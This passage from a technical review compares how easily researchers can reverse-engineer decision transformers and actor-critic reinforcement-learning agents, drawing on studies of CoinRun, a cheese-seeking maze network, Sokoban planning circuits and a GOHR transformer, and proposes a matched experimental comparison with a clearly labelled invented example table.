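| Persists | remains closer to its starting state than the encodings of other subtasks do | the controller is applied again at every step |

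By this definition, the experiments don't establish that the sequence model has a goal of its own. During internal reinforcement learning, the metacontroller's code keeps a subgoal active, and the policy that chooses the codes learns the order of the colours. The sequence model supplies the ability to reach each colour, and its weights never change.

A transformer also has no recurrent state to hold a goal over many steps. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that their coding model repeatedly infers its current subtask from the instructions and the code written so far. The gridworld transformer has no instructions, so it would have to infer the subgoal from its own earlier moves, while the robot's state-space model could carry the subgoal forward in its recurrent state. A researcher could test this by turning a controller on for a few steps, turning it off, and checking whether the agent continues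 to the same square.

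## Judging whether sequence models are easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critic networks

In the comments on *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom asked Alexander Turner about the pros and cons of interpreting a decision transformer instead of an actor-critic agent, and suggested studying analogous circuits in both. Turner was supervising a team that studied a maze-solving actor-critic network. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing circuits in the two kinds of agent. The available evidence comes from separate projects with different networks and tasks, and the most complete account of how an agent chooses its moves is of an actor-critic network.

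### Why a small transformer might be easier

Neel Nanda, who helped develop the transformer circuits framework, guessed that small transformers with discrete inputs might be the easiest agents to interpret. He thought that token sequences suit discrete, logical structure better than convolutional networks do, and that attention makes it easier to see where information moves. He held this view weakly and warned that smaller models may have more features sharing the same dimensions, and that small image models had generally been harder to interpret than large ones.

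Nanda's guess is about the architecture. He was advising people who wanted to interpret agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it covers a transformer trained by an actor-critic method as well as a decision transformer. He was separately concerned that the best action in a situation can change during reinforcement learning, because whether an action is good depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A decision transformer learns from fixed records, which makes its training simpler to study but doesn't guarantee a simpler network.

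Turner missed being able to split a residual stream into the contributions of separate heads, as he could with a transformer. His team's network had sixteen convolutional layers by his count (the later paper gives 15). It has residual connections, but pooling and nonlinear functions transform the running total between its blocks, so the outputs of early layers don't simply add up at the end. Outputs do add up in Bloom's one-layer model, although layer normalisation complicates the split in MemoryDT.

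Decision transformers also have an input that ordinary actor-critic agents lack, the return-to-go, which a researcher can vary without changing the observation. Bloom compared this to finding a distant object by making its lights flash. With an actor-critic agent, the researcher usually has to change the observation, which also changes everything the network computes from it.

But researchers also have more behaviour to explain because of the return-to-go. An actor-critic agent normally has one policy. MemoryDT can walk to the right object or the wrong one depending on the return-to-go, and it imitates an agent at two temperatures.

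### Tracing the value output in CoinRun

An actor-critic agent's critic estimates future reward, which gives researchers a convenient number to work with. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this estimate to interpret a convolutional network they had trained with PPO on CoinRun. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and collect a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output estimates the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

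To find out which objects raise or lower the estimate, they used integrated gradients. If F(a) is the value computed from the activations a of a hidden layer, the share of activation i is

a_i × the average of ∂F/∂a_i along the straight line from 0 to a

The shares add up exactly to F(a) − F(0), so an exact split is possible in a convolutional network too. But the shares don't predict the effect of removing one activation. Suppose F(a) = a_1 × a_2, with a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 3. Each activation gets a share of 3, for a total of 6, but setting either activation to zero removes all 6. The direct contributions in Bloom's one-layer model don't predict the effect of a removal either, because removing a head also changed the MLP's contribution.

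Hilton and colleagues combined the activations into a few features and found that those in the third of the five convolutional layers responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. They then looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. Once, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. A decision transformer that outputs only actions has no value estimate to check this way. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, though, so explaining the value estimate does not always explain the action.

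To test the features, researchers edited the weights so that the next layer ignored one feature's direction. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent collided with when it failed.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
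| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the 0.97%. But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways to detect them. These failure rates are better evidence than the ablations of Bloom's one-layer model, because he illustrated those ablations with selected situations.

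Hilton and colleagues had also designed the network to be readable. They used five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object features in one layer, and removed the residual connections so that all information had to pass through every layer. They wanted to read one layer at a time and found this easier without residual connections, but researchers who add up contributions to the logits want those connections. Which architecture is easier to interpret therefore depends partly on the method.

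### A goal location inside a maze network

Turner's team published its results in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network has 3.5 million parameters, and other researchers had trained it with PPO on 100,000 mazes. During training, the agent earned reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

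About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The team inspected these grids and found 11 channels whose active positions followed the cheese. To test them, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze, at squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, in 200 mazes. The agent's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

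Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often made the agent walk towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions that lead to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so they concluded that the network has other circuits for finding it.

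Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

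This account is about as complete as the one for MemoryDT. In both cases, researchers found where the network represents an important fact and changed its behaviour by editing that representation, but did not trace how the later layers turn the fact into a route. The maze network is much larger and takes pixels as input, so the result is evidence that this kind of analysis is not limited to small sequence models.

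### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a recurrent convolutional network had learned to plan in Sokoban without being given a simulator of the game. The network was trained by an actor-critic method for 250 million steps and solves 97.3% of unseen levels. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs all three layers three times before each move.

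Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers stored for that square, but did much better than a probe on the raw observation. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps.

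Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and the appropriate direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
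|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are a useful control because they had the same typical length as the probe vectors. Their success rates varied widely between sets, so the results for boxes are less convincing in the first two layers than in the third.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels already represent the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent paths of boxes or the agent. Clearing the stored values in these channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for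 the other 37. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. The input layers are linear, so the researchers could multiply the layers' weights together, much as one multiplies out a transformer's QK and OV circuits. The resulting filters activate path channels on a few squares next to boxes and targets. Other filters then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

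Walls produce negative activations, which stop the extension. The same filters carry the negative values back along a dead-end path, erasing it so that another path can grow. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates. Another set of channels copies the planned direction at the agent's square, which the network converts into the next action.

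Several interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both plans stayed active. When they made the activations at certain walls positive, the plan went through a wall. Strengthening the extension filters by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. In a test on 10,000 moves, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different action that they chose.

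| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the path of a box | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for the path of a box | 82.5% |
| Channels for the path of the agent | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for the path of the agent | 20.7% |

The 99.7% result is the least informative because those channels are almost the output. The box channels are more informative about the plan, and they worked slightly better than probes. The agent channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

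Taufeeque and colleagues found the same types of filter in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. They consider their description the most detailed of any network of this complexity, though it is still partial because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. No published account of a decision transformer is nearly as detailed. Bloom also derived a one-layer circuit from the weights, but it explains only one behaviour at positive targets in one network.

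The value output contributed little to this success. The researchers only guess that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so a long plan should have a lower value than a short one, yet the path activations don't weaken with length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

### Why the studies can't be compared directly

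The decision transformers and the actor-critic agents differ in much more than how researchers trained them.

| Study | Network | Training | Observation | Layouts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision Transformer Interpretability* | 1-layer transformer | recorded actions | 147 integers | 1 room |
| *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* | 3-layer transformer | recorded actions | yes-or-no entries | 4 |
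| Hilton and colleagues | 5 convolutional layers | actor-critic | 64 × 64 pixels | new level each time |
| Mini and colleagues | 15 convolutional layers | actor-critic | 64 × 64 pixels | 100,000 |
| Bush and colleagues | recurrent convolutional | actor-critic | yes-or-no entries | 900,000 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | recurrent convolutional | actor-critic | one coloured pixel per square | 900,000 |

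The variety of training levels may matter most. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. Each figure in the table is the average for two networks trained on the same number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
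| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied levels force a network to learn general features, which people can recognise, while a network trained on few levels can memorise irrelevant details. They call this hypothesis highly unproven, and the judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. If it is right, the small number of layouts in their tasks made both of Bloom's models harder to interpret.

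The convolutional networks also had a spatial advantage because each channel is a map, so a researcher can see where the cheese is by looking at it. The same weights apply at every position, so the network doesn't have to relearn what a box looks like on each square. MemoryDT encodes the whole view as one token of 256 numbers and had to learn a separate vector for a key at every position. Its attention patterns show information moving between time steps but not between squares, which weakens Nanda's argument for this design. The maze-solving transformers avoid part of the problem by giving each square its own token.

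This advantage depends on the task. Bush and colleagues trained the same type of network on Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food while ghosts chase it. Their probe for the agent's future direction, which had worked in Sokoban, found little. A version limited to the next 16 steps did better, but they weren't sure which concept the network represents. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) reports that a linear probe could decode one agent's representation of its partner's intention in a 9 × 7 gridworld, but the same approach failed in the cooking game Overcooked because the networks had a different structure.

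Bush and colleagues also came closest to a controlled comparison of architectures because they kept the task and the training method the same. They tested a network with one layer that runs nine times per move, one with nine layers that run once, and one with 24 residual blocks and no memory. They used probes to find plans in all three, but only a few layers of the nine-layer network contained them clearly. For the edits to work, the nine-layer and residual networks needed probe vectors four times as strong as the one-layer network did. The residual network was easiest to control at its first layer, although probes were more accurate at later layers. Architecture therefore affects where the plan is and how easily researchers can edit it, but none of these networks was a transformer.

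The amount of work behind each result also differs. Bloom began the one-layer project as coursework and spent about four months, mostly on his own, on the pipeline that produced MemoryDT. Taufeeque and colleagues had already published a study of their Sokoban network and could also build on Bush's probes. This extra work may partly explain why their account is more detailed. Comparing the networks by parameter count wouldn't correct for it, because the decision transformers were smaller but are still less completely explained.

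### Transformers trained by actor-critic methods

Transformers can learn from more than records. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interprets a six-layer transformer trained partly by an actor-critic method. The transformer plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the agent puts coloured shapes into four buckets and a hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. The two possible rules assign every shape to different buckets. The agent isn't told which rule applies, so it has to try a move and learn from the response.

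The transformer first learned to imitate a program's successful moves, mainly so that it would choose valid squares. It then trained by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues describe, it tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if that move is rejected.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the transformer chooses its moves. For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of the decisions involving a given bucket. But the bucket features together were right only 51.3% of the time. If the agent used each bucket in a quarter of its decisions, these features would be active in about 0.25 / 0.513 = 49% of all decisions, often enough to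 easily cover every relevant case.

The result for buckets is also unsurprising, because the chosen bucket is part of the agent's action. Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the action logits as well as the activations, which encourages it to keep information about the bucket. Single features are more interesting, such as one that is active when the agent tries a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, before it can know the rule. These features match the strategy, but the researchers did not edit them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

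The study shows that standard tools can find recognisable features in a transformer trained this way. It can't show whether actor-critic training makes a transformer harder to interpret, because Tan and colleagues didn't analyse the same network after the imitation stage alone. An easy first step would be to save the weights at the end of that stage and repeat the analysis on them. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom lost some time before training MemoryDT trying to produce its training records with a transformer trained by online reinforcement learning, before switching to a convolutional agent.

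### A matched comparison

A fair test would train a transformer and a recurrent convolutional network on the same task, each once by an actor-critic method and once by predicting recorded actions. The scores below are invented. They represent how well the best circuit account predicts the effects of interventions, where 0 is no better than a simple guess and 1 is perfect.

| | Actor-critic training | Recorded actions |
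|---|---|---|
| Recurrent convolutional network | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Most existing work compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, where the difference is 0.20. Readers need the full table to see that 0.15 of it comes from the architecture and 0.05 from the training. The two effects might also not be additive, since actor-critic training could make one architecture harder to interpret and leave the other unchanged.

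Agents trained to predict recorded actions should be tested both with and without a return-to-go during training. Otherwise, a benefit of learning from fixed records could be mistaken for a benefit of being able to vary the return-to-go. A transformer that receives each square of the view as a separate token would help to separate the effect of attention from the effect of compressing the view into one vector.

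The score has to allow for how often interventions do nothing. Suppose researchers predict whether each of 100 edits will change the agent's action, and that in one network 60 of the edits have no effect. Someone who always predicts "no change" would be right 60% of the time. A suitable score is

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An account that is right 88% of the time scores (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.70. In a second network where 85 edits have no effect, an account that is right 91% of the time scores (0.91 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 0.40, despite its higher accuracy. The researchers should write down their predictions before running the edits, and include edits they expect to have no effect. The success rates in the Sokoban studies measure whether an edit chosen to change the behaviour does so, which is an easier test.

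A fair comparison would need several networks of each kind, with the same observations and similar success rates. Parameter counts are harder to match fairly, because a convolutional network reuses the same weights at different positions on the board. The analysts should also spend equal time on each network and study them in random order, since what they learn from one makes the next easier.

Sokoban would be a good task for this test because researchers already know what one solution looks like, though that knowledge could bias them towards looking for the same solution in a transformer. Minigrid's Memory task takes less compute, and two of the four kinds of network already exist for it, but it has only four layouts and would need more variety.

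### Copying a trained agent into a fresh network

Nanda proposed a different way to study the effect of training. A researcher takes an agent trained by reinforcement learning and trains a new network to produce the same logits in the same situations. The researcher then reverse-engineers the copy and looks for its circuits in the original. If p(a) is the original agent's probability for action a and q(a) is the copy's, one suitable loss is

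−the sum over all actions a of p(a) × ln q(a)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Recorded actions give the same result on average but with more noise. If the original agent's probabilities for three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, one record contains only one of the three actions, while the logits give all three probabilities at once.

Nanda guessed that the two networks would have similar circuits but that the original would contain many "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and later became obsolete. For example, an agent might first learn a crude rule for avoiding walls and later learn to plan routes that never hit one. Training may put little pressure on the network to remove the old rule. A copy learns only from the finished agent, so it might never develop the rule. Nanda also suggested making the copy smaller, which might make it easier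 to interpret.

Some indirect evidence suggests that trained agents contain many parameters they don't need. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports subnetworks that keep an agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of its parameters. These subnetworks appear early in training, and applying them as masks to undertrained versions of the agent improves its play, so some of the removed parameters seem to make it play worse. But the unneeded parameters may never have been useful. A network trained by copying could contain just as many, and it could have leftovers from its own early training.

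A cleaner copy would not by itself confirm Nanda's explanation. In an actor-critic agent with a shared network, some features may serve only the critic. A copy trained to match only the action logits doesn't need those features, so it could be simpler for a reason unrelated to leftovers. To rule this out, the researcher could train the copy to match the value output as well, using the same architecture as the original. Checkpoints from the original's training would allow a more direct test, because removing a leftover should hurt the agent early in training but not at the end.

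MemoryDT resembles such a copy because it learned from the actions of a recurrent convolutional agent trained with PPO. But it has a different architecture and a return-to-go input, and it learned from actions sampled at two temperatures instead of from logits. A commenter under Bloom's first post described training a similar model on a mixture of random actions and the actions of a value-based agent in a simple grid game. The model took the trained agent's actions when given a return-to-go of 1 and chose evenly among all actions when given 0. Models like these combine several policies, so they are less suitable for Nanda's test than a plain copy.

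Nobody seems to have compared MemoryDT's circuits with those of the agent it learned from. The decoy experiment would be an easy place to start. In that experiment, adding two balls to the view made MemoryDT act largely as if the instruction were a ball instead of a key. A researcher could show the original agent the same altered view. If it responds in the same way, the weakness may come from the task or from the behaviour that MemoryDT copied. If it doesn't, the two networks must detect the instruction differently, even though they choose nearly the same actions in ordinary episodes.
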